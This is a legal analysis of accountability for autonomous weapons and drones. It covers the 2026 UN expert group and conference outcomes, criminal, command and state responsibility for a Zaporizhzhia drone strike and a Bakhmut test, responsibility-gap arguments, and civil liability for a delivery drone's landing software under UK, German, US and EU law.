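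The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on the night of 4 September. As the chair described it in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It lists measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. It also requires that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

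That last requirement is weaker than it may seem. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair had introduced a revised draft the day before and explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon's use and effects "can be understood". An army could arguably comply by having a clear manual, even if the soldier who launched the drone had never read it.

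Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and design and development. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. These two countries also had the group remove a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays The Washington Post. The Post's account, as Tan reports it, describes a closed meeting in which the two countries each had about ten lawyers and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

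The removal of the term "traceability" from the agreed text could matter most after a strike, when investigators need logs to find out what the software detected and who set its limits. That term would have called for logs most clearly, but states can still require them under their own rules.

The chair also recorded an understanding of which weapons the text covers. If the people carrying out an attack have picked out a particular formation of vehicles, that formation is a "specific group of targets". If they give only a category and the system determines which objects to engage, the text covers the weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. This distinction is close to the one between lock-on and category search. The chair added that coverage depends on what a system can do, rather than its designed purpose or main function, so the text may also cover a drone that can search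 by category but mostly uses lock-on.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. That could prove true in some settings, but outsiders would have little way to check if each government alone decided how to control its weapons.

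The United States also prefers national controls that follow existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but said it reads the wording on control as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control. It added that the report should not lead to a binding treaty and does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

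The case against a new treaty is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Existing rules already forbid a launch when people can't direct the weapon or limit its effects as the law requires. These rules apply to every kind of drone, including kinds that treaty drafters haven't foreseen. A new treaty's additional rules wouldn't bind states that refused to join.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each army's interpretation. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches", and Panama said human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It doubts that a weapon using a target profile could reliably recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

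A specific rule would make responsibility easier to establish. A prosecutor who relies on the duty to take feasible precautions has to argue about what was feasible at the time. If a treaty restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, the prosecutor could start from the fact that a soldier had set a drone to hunt for buses, which are not. The advantage would be smaller if the treaty only repeated words such as "appropriate". Even the ICRC's preferred measures leave the size of the search area and the length of the search to judgement, so both could still be disputed in court.

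### The November 2026 conference

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. A group of 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany and Brazil, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny. A clear majority at the conference supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). JURIST names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of the campaign for a protocol.

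Published counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, says 130 countries favour a binding instrument. That figure must include countries outside the convention, which has 128 members. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention.

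These majorities could not decide the matter, because the convention works by consensus and a single objection can block a decision. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

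The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Until at least 2028, a court deciding how much control a drone's users should have had will probably have to rely on the general rules of attack, national policies and evidence about the particular flight, because no treaty on autonomous weapons is likely to answer the question. That evidence could include who drew the boundary, whether anyone could recall the drone and how many requests per minute the reviewer had to answer.

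## Commanders, operators and states after an unlawful strike

After an unlawful strike, prosecutors can charge the people who launched the drone, or their superiors for failing to stop them. An injured state can demand reparation from the state whose forces launched it. These cases require different proof. The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 is useful for comparing them because people made one choice, software was meant to make the next, and the drone hit a building on the way, killing three people.

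### The choice of a petrol station

People apparently chose the petrol station as the target, and whether that choice was lawful does not depend on whether a pilot or a neural network steered the drone over the last few hundred metres. A petrol station may be a military objective if it regularly fuels army lorries, but one that serves commuters normally is not.

The accounts in The Insider and Meduza mention no military use of the station. Russia could argue that any fuel sold in a city near the front may end up in an army vehicle, but that argument is weak. The International Bar Association's *Strategy of darkness*, which discusses International Criminal Court (ICC) arrest warrants over attacks on power grids, notes that a military advantage must be direct and concrete, and a marginal effect on the enemy's logistics is not enough. A court would want to know who bought fuel there and what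 Russian intelligence had reported about the station.

Suppose, to begin with, that the station was civilian and that the people who chose it knew this.

### Charging the people who launched the drone

Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime alone or jointly, order it, or help others commit it. It can therefore apply to both the soldier who programmed the drone and the officer who gave the order. The drone is legally a weapon, like a rifle, and the people who use it commit the crime.

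Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian object. Bo and colleagues point out that this is a crime of conduct, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the attack killed or injured anyone. Sending a drone to destroy a civilian petrol station meets the conduct part of the definition even if the drone hits a wall first. The prosecutor still has to prove intent, and soldiers who honestly believed that the enemy army used the station would lack it, even if they had been careless.

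Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. The crime of attacking a civilian object does not require anyone to have intended the deaths. The operators also seem to have chosen more than a category, since they picked one station and left the software to find a tank there.

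The question matters more for another crime in Article 8, launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. The words "clearly" and "overall" make this crime harder to prove than a breach of the ordinary proportionality rule. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused knew the attack would cause that harm.

That can depend on how a court counts attacks. Suppose each flight of this kind has a 10% chance of killing a bystander. A soldier who launches one drone takes a 10% risk, but an officer who orders 50 flights can be 99.5% sure that at least one will kill a bystander. The officer was therefore practically certain of a death if the 50 flights count as a single attack, but took only a 10% risk each time if every flight counts separately. Even practical certainty would not be enough for a conviction unless the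 expected harm was also clearly excessive.

Proof of intent often comes from video. In September 2024 a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old cyclist in Kherson, for nearly 300 metres and then dropped a munition that injured her, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025). *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, by T4P, a Ukrainian initiative that documents war crimes, says an operator's view of the target can help establish what the operator knew and which target they chose. Footage of a long pursuit would make it hard to claim that the strike was a mistake.

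Nobody watched the Zaporizhzhia drone's approach, so evidence of intent would have to come from orders, coordinates and the images stored on board. These could be good evidence, because a mission file that lists a petrol station as the target records a human choice about as clearly as a video does. But if the operators had sent the drone to search a whole district for fuel tanks, the file would not specify any particular civilian object.

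The drone at Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so its operators had no abort button. With a working radio link, an operator who saw that the software had selected a bus and didn't abort might also be charged for that failure. Bo and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether such a failure amounts to committing a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to act against grave breaches, its most serious violations, when they result from a failure to act under a duty, but the states that negotiated the Rome Statute rejected a general rule on omissions. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime under either treaty, though it can help prove intent.

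### A prosecution under Additional Protocol I

National courts can also try people for grave breaches of Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. States must prosecute or extradite suspects whatever their nationality, so a Russian officer who travelled abroad could face trial there. Soldiers normally have immunity for lawful acts of war, but not for war crimes.

Under the Protocol, an unlawful attack is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury, so a prosecutor has to link the launch to the deaths or injuries. Bo and colleagues warn that this can be difficult when nobody can explain why software chose a target. The link is simpler at Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times that the drone exploded when it hit a wall, so a court would not have to work out why a detector mistook one object for another.

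The greater difficulty is that not every attack on a civilian building is a grave breach of the Protocol. Grave breaches include making civilians the object of attack, and launching an indiscriminate attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The prosecutor would have to prove that the attackers aimed at the people around the station or knew the harm would be excessive.

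The ICRC and international tribunals hold that "wilfully" in the Protocol includes recklessness. That reading could help a prosecutor who argues that anyone sending an armed drone to a busy petrol station accepts that it may hit customers. It would help much less in prosecuting an indiscriminate attack, because the definition of that offence also includes the words "in the knowledge", which seem to require more than awareness of a risk. The reading therefore only partly fills the gap left by the Rome Statute.

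### Charging a superior

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control when the crimes result from a failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so many lawyers hope this rule can deal with autonomous weapons.

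But a commander is liable under Article 28 only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, because it can't have the required intent or knowledge. If its software selects a school bus as a target and the operator had no idea that this might happen, no subordinate has committed a crime. The commander then isn't liable under that article, however careless he or she was.

Bo and colleagues note that comparing a drone to a human subordinate, as some scholars do, conflicts with principles the Geneva expert group agreed in 2019, under which accountability cannot pass to machines. The comparison also fits badly with a commander's duty to punish, since a commander can't discipline a drone or hand it over for trial. And if effective control means being able to monitor the drone and abort its mission, as some lawyers suggest, a commander could avoid responsibility by sending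 drones with no communications link.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) first says that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons, and later calls it a key way of holding people accountable for them. The second claim is right only when the commander's subordinates have committed a crime. If soldiers knowingly program drones to attack civilian petrol stations, a colonel who receives their target lists and does nothing can be responsible.

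On the facts assumed so far, this rule could therefore apply to senior officers for the Zaporizhzhia strike. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May. That would have given superiors about two months to find out what their units were targeting.

Article 28 is harder to apply to technical carelessness. Bo and colleagues cite the view that commanders are negligent if they know an available software update would make a weapon more accurate and don't install it. Article 28 covers that negligence only if it is tied to a subordinate's crime. Without such a crime, the prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly and prove intent.

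### What the state owes

Lawyers decide whether a state is responsible for a strike mainly by applying articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but states widely accept them. Under them, soldiers' conduct counts as the state's own, even if they exceed their orders. An injured state doesn't have to name the soldier or prove guilt, unless the rule the soldier broke requires a certain state of mind.

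The article that called command responsibility a key mechanism also argues that unpredictable machine behaviour is hard to attribute to a state. This is unconvincing when soldiers launched the machine, because launching the weapon, approving it and setting its limits are all human conduct. A private software developer's conduct is harder to attribute. Bo and colleagues explain that it counts as the state's only if the developer acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. The state may still be responsible for its own failures, such as not reviewing the weapon.

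States disagree about the legal consequences of accidents. The United States says that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation of the law of war. Switzerland says that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm when an autonomous weapon malfunctions or does something unexpected. If a well-tested drone malfunctioned and hit a clinic after its users had taken every feasible precaution, there would probably be no breach under the American view, while the Swiss view leaves more room for one. The disagreement matters little when soldiers deliberately attack a civilian petrol station.

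Russia may owe reparation for the Zaporizhzhia deaths even if the petrol station was a lawful target and the software worked as designed, because the invasion itself broke the ban on using force against another state. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council made Iraq liable for any direct loss that resulted, so claimants didn't have to prove that each attack broke the law of war. In November 2022 the General Assembly called for Russia to make reparation for the damage caused by its unlawful acts in Ukraine, including the aggression.

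A state that supplies drones can also be responsible if it knowingly helps another state break the law. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also have intended to help.

### Changing one fact at a time

The results change if one fact about the Zaporizhzhia strike changes. Each row below after the first changes only the fact named.

| Facts | Charge against the people who launched it | Charge against superiors under Article 28 | Breach by the state in this attack |
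|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian station, as they knew | Strong under the Rome Statute | Strong if superiors should have known and did nothing | Yes |
| The station was fuelling army lorries | Only if they knew that civilian harm would be clearly excessive | Only if a subordinate committed that crime | Depends on proportionality and precautions |
| They sent the drone to an army depot, but the software chose a heating-oil tank beside some flats | Weak, unless they were practically certain of such an error | Usually none, since no subordinate committed a crime | Yes if they neglected feasible precautions; otherwise disputed |
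| Civilian station, and nobody had tested the model in a city | As strong as in the first row; no need to prove a software fault | As strong as in the first row | Yes, with a further breach if Russia skipped the required review |

If the station was a lawful target, the route matters much more. The attackers had to consider the people a crash might kill along the way, as well as those at the pumps. A court could ask why they did not attack at night, approach over open ground or use a piloted drone. If they had no feasible alternative and expected little civilian harm, three deaths would not by themselves prove a violation.

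Machine discretion matters most in the case of the heating-oil tank, because the software chose an unlawful target although people had chosen a lawful one. Evidence about the choice of depot would therefore help the defence. The prosecution would have to rely on what the accused knew about the software's mistakes, the distance to the flats and the limits they had set. A collision on the way to the depot would instead require evidence about navigation and steering.

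Using an untested model matters far more to legal responsibility when the target was lawful than when people deliberately chose a civilian one. Those who chose a civilian target are already at fault for that choice, but if the target was lawful, the lack of testing could support a charge of recklessness where the law allows one. If Ukraine is right that Russia was using the city to test these drones, the people in charge chose to look for faults where a fault could easily kill someone.

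### Whether the International Criminal Court could hear the case

The ICC has jurisdiction over war crimes committed on the territory of a member state, whatever the nationality of the accused. Ukraine became a member on 1 January 2025, so the ICC can investigate Russians for a strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, although Russia is not a member and rejects the court's authority.

The court's jurisdiction over events before 2025 comes from declarations that Ukraine made in 2014 and 2015. The 2015 declaration covers events from 20 February 2014 onwards and has no end date, so it appears to include the reported Bakhmut test of mid-2024. When Ukraine joined the court, it declared that for seven years from 2025 it would not accept jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Because the test happened before that period, this declaration doesn't clearly protect anyone involved, but lawyers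 disagree about its effect.

In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for the Russian commanders Sergei Kobylash, Viktor Sokolov, Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The alleged crimes include directing attacks at civilian objects and causing clearly excessive civilian harm. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime, so these allegations remain unproven.

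Jurisdiction doesn't guarantee a trial. The court has no police force, normally can't try people in their absence, and steps in only when states are unwilling or unable to prosecute. It must also find a case grave enough, and a single strike that killed three people might not qualify unless it was part of a larger campaign. Ukrainian courts do try Russians in their absence, but those convicted won't go to prison unless Ukraine captures them or another country hands them over.

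### The reported test near Bakhmut

Sari analyses the Bakhmut test on the assumption that, as the manufacturer says, ten drones attacked without a link to an operator. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says at least two soldiers died. If the operators had good reason to expect no civilians in the zone, the test raised no proportionality problem for civilian lives. In Sari's view, it still raised questions about verifying targets, sparing soldiers who surrender and avoiding damage to civilian property.

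Sari argues that the legally required verification was incomplete at launch because nobody had yet selected the targets. On this argument, the drones had to be able to check, for example, whether a soldier was too badly wounded to fight, and using them was unlawful if they couldn't. The legal duty still belongs to the people, so this requirement is best read as a condition on when they may rely on the software.

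A defender of the test could reply that the duty covers only what is feasible, and that artillery crews can't examine each soldier before firing either. But the organisers would have to explain why it wasn't feasible to use drones with a pilot watching through a camera, since these were common on that front in 2024 and a weapons test can usually wait.

The law forbids attackers to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. Sari argues that if the drones couldn't recognise a clear surrender, using them may have broken this rule even if nobody tried to surrender. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes the manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The remark sounds damaging, but it came from a company head speaking to the press two years later, not from a commander giving an order.

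Soldiers can't surrender to a shell, but lawyers don't usually regard shelling as a refusal to spare survivors. A drone that approaches and singles out one soldier is different, because at that distance a pilot might see raised hands. Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted Ukrainian drones. The argument against the test is therefore fairly strong if the drones attacked individual soldiers at close range, and weaker if they attacked occupied vehicles or trenches.

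Even in a zone without civilians, an attack on soldiers can destroy homes. Sari says that because the software made the final choice of target, it had to be able to assess whether the expected damage was excessive, or at least to detect the risk and not attack. People could instead draw the zone around fields with no buildings, which would leave the software much less to assess. It is unknown whether the test's organisers did so.

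If a soldier tried to surrender to the Bakhmut drones, Ukraine might have broken the law of war without any individual committing a crime. The ICC's definition of the crime of refusing to spare survivors requires a declaration or order directed at subordinate forces, and a setting in a drone's software is not an order to anyone. The crime of killing a soldier who has surrendered requires the accused to know the facts that show the surrender. Nobody was watching the drones, so nobody could have known those facts.

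### The argument for a responsibility gap

Philosophers described such cases before anyone reported one. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to hold either responsible, and that society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can be held responsible.

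Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers a highly autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they did not determine the weapon's choice. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose the victim, and the more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

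Both arguments are strongest for machines far more independent than the drones in Ukraine. A drone that looks for propane tanks at a chosen petrol station leaves many important decisions to people, and its detector normally doesn't keep learning during the flight.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He argues that the people who decide how to program the weapon, those who decide to use it, and their superiors can be held responsible for war crimes committed with it. A 2026 article in *Small Wars Journal* also holds that commanders remain legally responsible, but warns that the chain of responsibility is harder to trace once AI selects the targets.

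Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that a law based on individual intent works badly when a drone flies behind enemy lines without a pilot and nobody can check what it saw. People who use a drone keep their legal duties, as Schmitt argues, but it can still be hard to convict them. If the heating-oil tank explodes because of an unexpected mistake, the people who launched the drone are still bound by the law of war but may be innocent of any crime.

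In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenges the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. People can control an outcome without controlling every step towards it. The officer who ordered the Zaporizhzhia flight could have prevented all three deaths by keeping the drone on the ground. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody was in control, but blame also depends on what the officer could foresee. Someone who lends a car to a careful friend could have prevented the friend's accident by refusing, but is not to blame for it because they had no reason to expect it.

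Other critics accept that there may be a gap but doubt that it matters so much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that using an autonomous weapon can be just even if nobody is to blame for some of the deaths it causes. Similarly, engineers build bridges knowing there is a small risk of collapse. People are to blame if they accept too high a risk or build the bridge badly, but perhaps not if a sound bridge fails in a freak storm. Peter Königs goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) and questions whether such gaps are a serious problem at all.

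Suppose human pilots wrongly kill 20 civilians in 1,000 strikes, eight of them through carelessness, while well-tested drones wrongly kill 10 in the same number of strikes, none through carelessness. The drones save ten lives, but none of the ten victims' families can hold a guilty person to account. Anyone who cares most about preventing deaths should prefer the drones. Someone who agrees with Sparrow may still object, because the army has killed people in a way that leaves nobody responsible. An army can make this comparison only if it has reliable error rates for the places where it fights, and so far nobody has published such figures.

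### A guilty person, a responsible party and a working court

People often use "accountability gap" for three different problems: no person is guilty, no party of any kind is responsible, or a party is responsible but nobody can force it to answer for the strike.

If a drone hits a bread van because of an error its users had no good reason to expect, there may be no guilty person. The state can still be responsible, for example if its weapons reviewers did poor work and missed the fault. For no one to be responsible, the state must also have broken no rules and every company involved must be free of liability. That could happen when a defending army attacks a lawful target with every feasible precaution and a rare fault kills a passer-by. A faulty shell can have the same result, so this gap in the law existed before AI.

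If the station was civilian and the attackers knew it, the main problem after the Zaporizhzhia strike looks like enforcement. Individuals would be guilty and a state would be responsible, but Russia is unlikely to hand over its officers. The victims' families can't take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights over a strike in 2026, because Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022. They can enter claims in an international register of damage in The Hague. In December 2025 more than 30 governments signed a convention to create a commission that would decide such claims, but Russia has not agreed to pay them.

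Enforcement also depends on evidence. In *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Burak Oktenli argues that the law applies fully to groups of drones and that the difficulty is practical. If people confirm each drone's strike, the records can show who decided. If an operation's success depends on enough drones getting through, no single drone's log can show whether the whole operation was lawful. If one drone leads the rest, investigators can concentrate on the person who set its limits, but an enemy who deceives that drone may misdirect the whole group.

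Oktenli recommends records that nobody can alter afterwards. Before an army uses such a group of drones, Oktenli also wants reviewers to identify where human judgement enters. Even a complete log can show that the sensors reported an army lorry, but not whether an enemy had fed them false information.

### Making states pay without proof of a crime

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes making states pay for unlawful strikes by autonomous weapons when no individual is guilty of a crime. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argues that such a weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would have committed a war crime. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation, and Crootof uses "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war that make a state responsible. Similarly,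 in domestic law, a factory explosion can lead to compensation without a criminal conviction.

In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extends the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians. The family of the passer-by killed by a rare fault would then have a claim even though the army broke no rule. Claimants would still have to prove the harm and show which state's forces caused it, but they would not have to prove that an operator intended it or that the software was defective.

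States have accepted strict liability for dangerous machines before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. Strict liability for drone strikes would expose governments to much larger bills, because armies harm civilians in every major war, whereas satellites rarely cause accidental damage.

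Having to pay compensation could give an army a reason to test its drones. If each wrongful strike cost it $500,000 in compensation and better testing prevented four strikes, the testing would pay for itself at any cost up to $2 million. Crootof presents compensation as an addition to criminal trials. It would work badly as a replacement for them, because a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost.

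The scheme could also burden a country that is defending itself. Ukraine might have to compensate its own citizens for lawful strikes on invading troops, at a time when it could least afford to. Governments could address this by making the aggressor pay for harm that both sides cause, but someone would then have to decide which side was the aggressor, and the aggressor would have to accept the decision.

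Victims would also need somewhere to claim any new right to compensation. National courts often refuse to hear claims against foreign states because of state immunity, and armies may keep a weapon's design and training data secret. A claims commission that states had accepted in advance could avoid the immunity problem. It could also require the state to hand over the flight log, or presume that the state's drone caused the harm if the state did not produce the log.

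## Manufacturers, software suppliers and civil drone operators

Several countries already require owners of civil aircraft to pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault, as Crootof wants states to do after drone strikes. Suppose a delivery drone loses one of its two batteries over a town, and the other holds just enough charge to reach a footpath or a pond. The drone's software picks the footpath, and the drone lands on a pedestrian and breaks her leg, costing her £60,000 in lost wages and medical bills. The delivery company owns the drone, a manufacturer built it, and a separate software company wrote the landing program.

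Like the route planners described earlier, the program picks the option with the lowest expected penalty. Its developers set a penalty of 500 for hitting a person and 100 for destroying the drone. The program estimated a 10% chance of hitting someone on the footpath, which gave an expected penalty of 50. Going into the pond was certain to destroy the drone, which gave a penalty of 100, so the program chose the footpath. If the drone is worth £8,000, these settings equate hitting a person with losing five drones, or £40,000. The program would have chosen the pond if the penalty for hitting a person had been above 1,000.

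| Law | Who pays the pedestrian | Does the choice of the footpath matter? |
|---|---|---|
| UK strict liability | The drone's owner | No |
| German strict liability | The drone's keeper, up to a limit | Only for losses above the limit |
| Negligence, the usual rule in American states | Whoever was careless | Yes |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer, a component supplier or both | Yes, unless the battery failure is enough to win the case |

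### Owners who pay without fault

In the UK, section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner pay for loss or damage that the aircraft causes to people or property on the ground while it is flying, taking off or landing. This liability is strict, meaning that an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove negligence, so she can claim without knowing why a drone's battery failed or how its software made a decision. In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, expects strict liability to keep applying to air carriers that use autonomous aircraft.

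The rule has an exception for people whose own negligence caused or contributed to the damage. Walking along a footpath isn't negligent, but running under a falling drone to film it might be. The section's wording seems to rule out a strict liability claim even if the victim's negligence contributed only slightly. The person filming could still sue for negligence, but courts normally reduce damages in those claims in proportion to the victim's share of the blame.

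If the delivery company has hired the drone for more than fourteen days, it is liable instead of the owner, but only if the owner employs no pilot or other operating crew for the drone. A leasing firm whose staff supervise the flights from a control room may employ such a crew without realising it, and would then remain liable.

The owner can recover the money from anyone else legally liable for the accident, such as a careless battery maker. If nobody else is liable, the delivery company pays for the damage caused by a landing program it did not write and may never have been allowed to inspect. That is hard on the company, but unlike the pedestrian, it chose to fly over the town and can insure itself.

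Sections 33 to 43 of Germany's air traffic act, the *Luftverkehrsgesetz*, cover damage to people and things outside the aircraft. Section 33 makes the keeper liable, meaning whoever operates the aircraft on their own account and controls its use. The keeper must pay even if a freak storm caused the crash. This strict rule protects only outsiders, so an engineer helping with the flight could not rely on it. The rule also caps compensation for each injured person at €600,000, or €36,000 a year. A pedestrian paralysed at twenty could need far more and would have to prove fault to get the rest, which would make the penalties in the landing program important evidence.

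Swiss law also makes the keeper strictly liable for damage on the ground, whether or not the drone was flying itself. But Hänsenberger (2018), in *Die zivilrechtliche Haftung für autonome Drohnen unter Einbezug von Zulassungs- und Betriebsvorschriften*, found that if an algorithm's wrong decision causes a mid-air collision, the victims may be unable to recover anything, because neither fault-based liability nor product liability fits the case. The same is true of purely financial losses, as when a drone comes down on a tram line and the shops along it lose a day's trade. Hänsenberger proposes extending strict liability to mid-air collisions and purely financial losses when no pilot is steering the drone.

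Strict liability helps the pedestrian only if she can find the owner and the owner can pay. Registration helps her find the owner, and EU and UK rules require commercial operators to insure even light aircraft for roughly $1 million.

### Proving that someone was careless

A few American states have strict liability for damage on the ground, but in most of them the pedestrian would have to prove negligence. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent:

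A precaution is worth taking if its cost < chance of the harm × size of the harm

Here the precaution is landing in the pond, which would mean losing an £8,000 drone. Landing on the footpath carries a 10% chance of hitting someone, and the developers had to consider every injury that might happen. If one collision in twenty is fatal, a death counts as a loss of £2 million and every other collision costs £60,000, the average harm is £157,000 and the expected harm is £15,700. A careful developer would therefore have sent the drone into the pond. If every collision cost £60,000, the expected harm would be only £6,000, and choosing the footpath would look reasonable.

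Many people would reject the calculation altogether because the pedestrian never agreed to bear a risk so that a company could keep its drone, and a jury might well agree. Either way, the penalty settings give a court better evidence than it usually gets about a human pilot, because nobody wrote down the pilot's reasons for choosing one field over another.

A negligence claim also requires the pedestrian to work out who was careless. The delivery company may have skipped a battery check or planned a route above a busy path. The manufacturer may have bought poor batteries. The software company may have chosen bad penalties, or the manufacturer may have changed good ones. Each company holds some of the records and has a reason to blame the others.

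### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they took care. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers software, including AI, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national adoption by the law firm Reed Smith. The EU corrected this date from 9 December in the original text. Earlier drones stay under the old rules, so for some years two drones of the same model may fall under different laws.

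Suppose the accident happens in Munich and the drone is new enough for the directive to apply. The pedestrian can sue the manufacturer over the whole drone and the software company over its landing program. An online service, such as a feed that reports new cranes, counts as part of the drone if the drone can't do its job without it. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any business, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a drone is still responsible for the result.

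A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A drone's landing program could be defective even if it did exactly what its developers intended, because people on a footpath are entitled to expect it to avoid hitting them, even if that means destroying the drone. But if the only alternative were a playground, the footpath might be the safest place to land, and an injury there would not show that the program was defective.

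Courts also have to consider a product's ability to learn after sale. If the drone had learned from thousands of landings to favour footpaths, the manufacturer could not escape liability by pointing out that the program did not do this when it left the factory, because the manufacturer chose to sell a product that could change.

Responsibility for updates is a bigger change from the 1985 rules, under which a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the defect arose after sale. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that still controls the software is responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If the software company learned in March that its program underestimated the number of people on footpaths, and sent no correction before an accident in June, it could be liable. If it sent a correction but the delivery company didn't install it,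 the delivery company is responsible for the delay.

The directive protects only individuals, so the delivery company can't use it to claim for its wrecked drone and would have to rely on its contract with the manufacturer. Reed Smith advises businesses to check whether such contracts specify who must supply safety updates and who must hand over the information needed to defend a claim.

### Getting the evidence

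The pedestrian has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but most of the evidence is on the companies' computers. Under the directive, if she shows enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the documents.

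The court can also order a company to present the evidence in an understandable form. Otherwise, a manufacturer might hand over millions of lines of flight logs and leave the pedestrian to find the relevant entries. According to Reed Smith, this is a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure, and Belgium's government has acknowledged that it goes further than existing Belgian law.

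The directive also lets courts presume some facts unless the company disproves them. The presumptions help more with the battery than with the landing.

| What the pedestrian can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company refused to disclose relevant evidence | The drone was defective |
| The drone broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The drone was defective |
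| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury | The drone was defective |
| The drone was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

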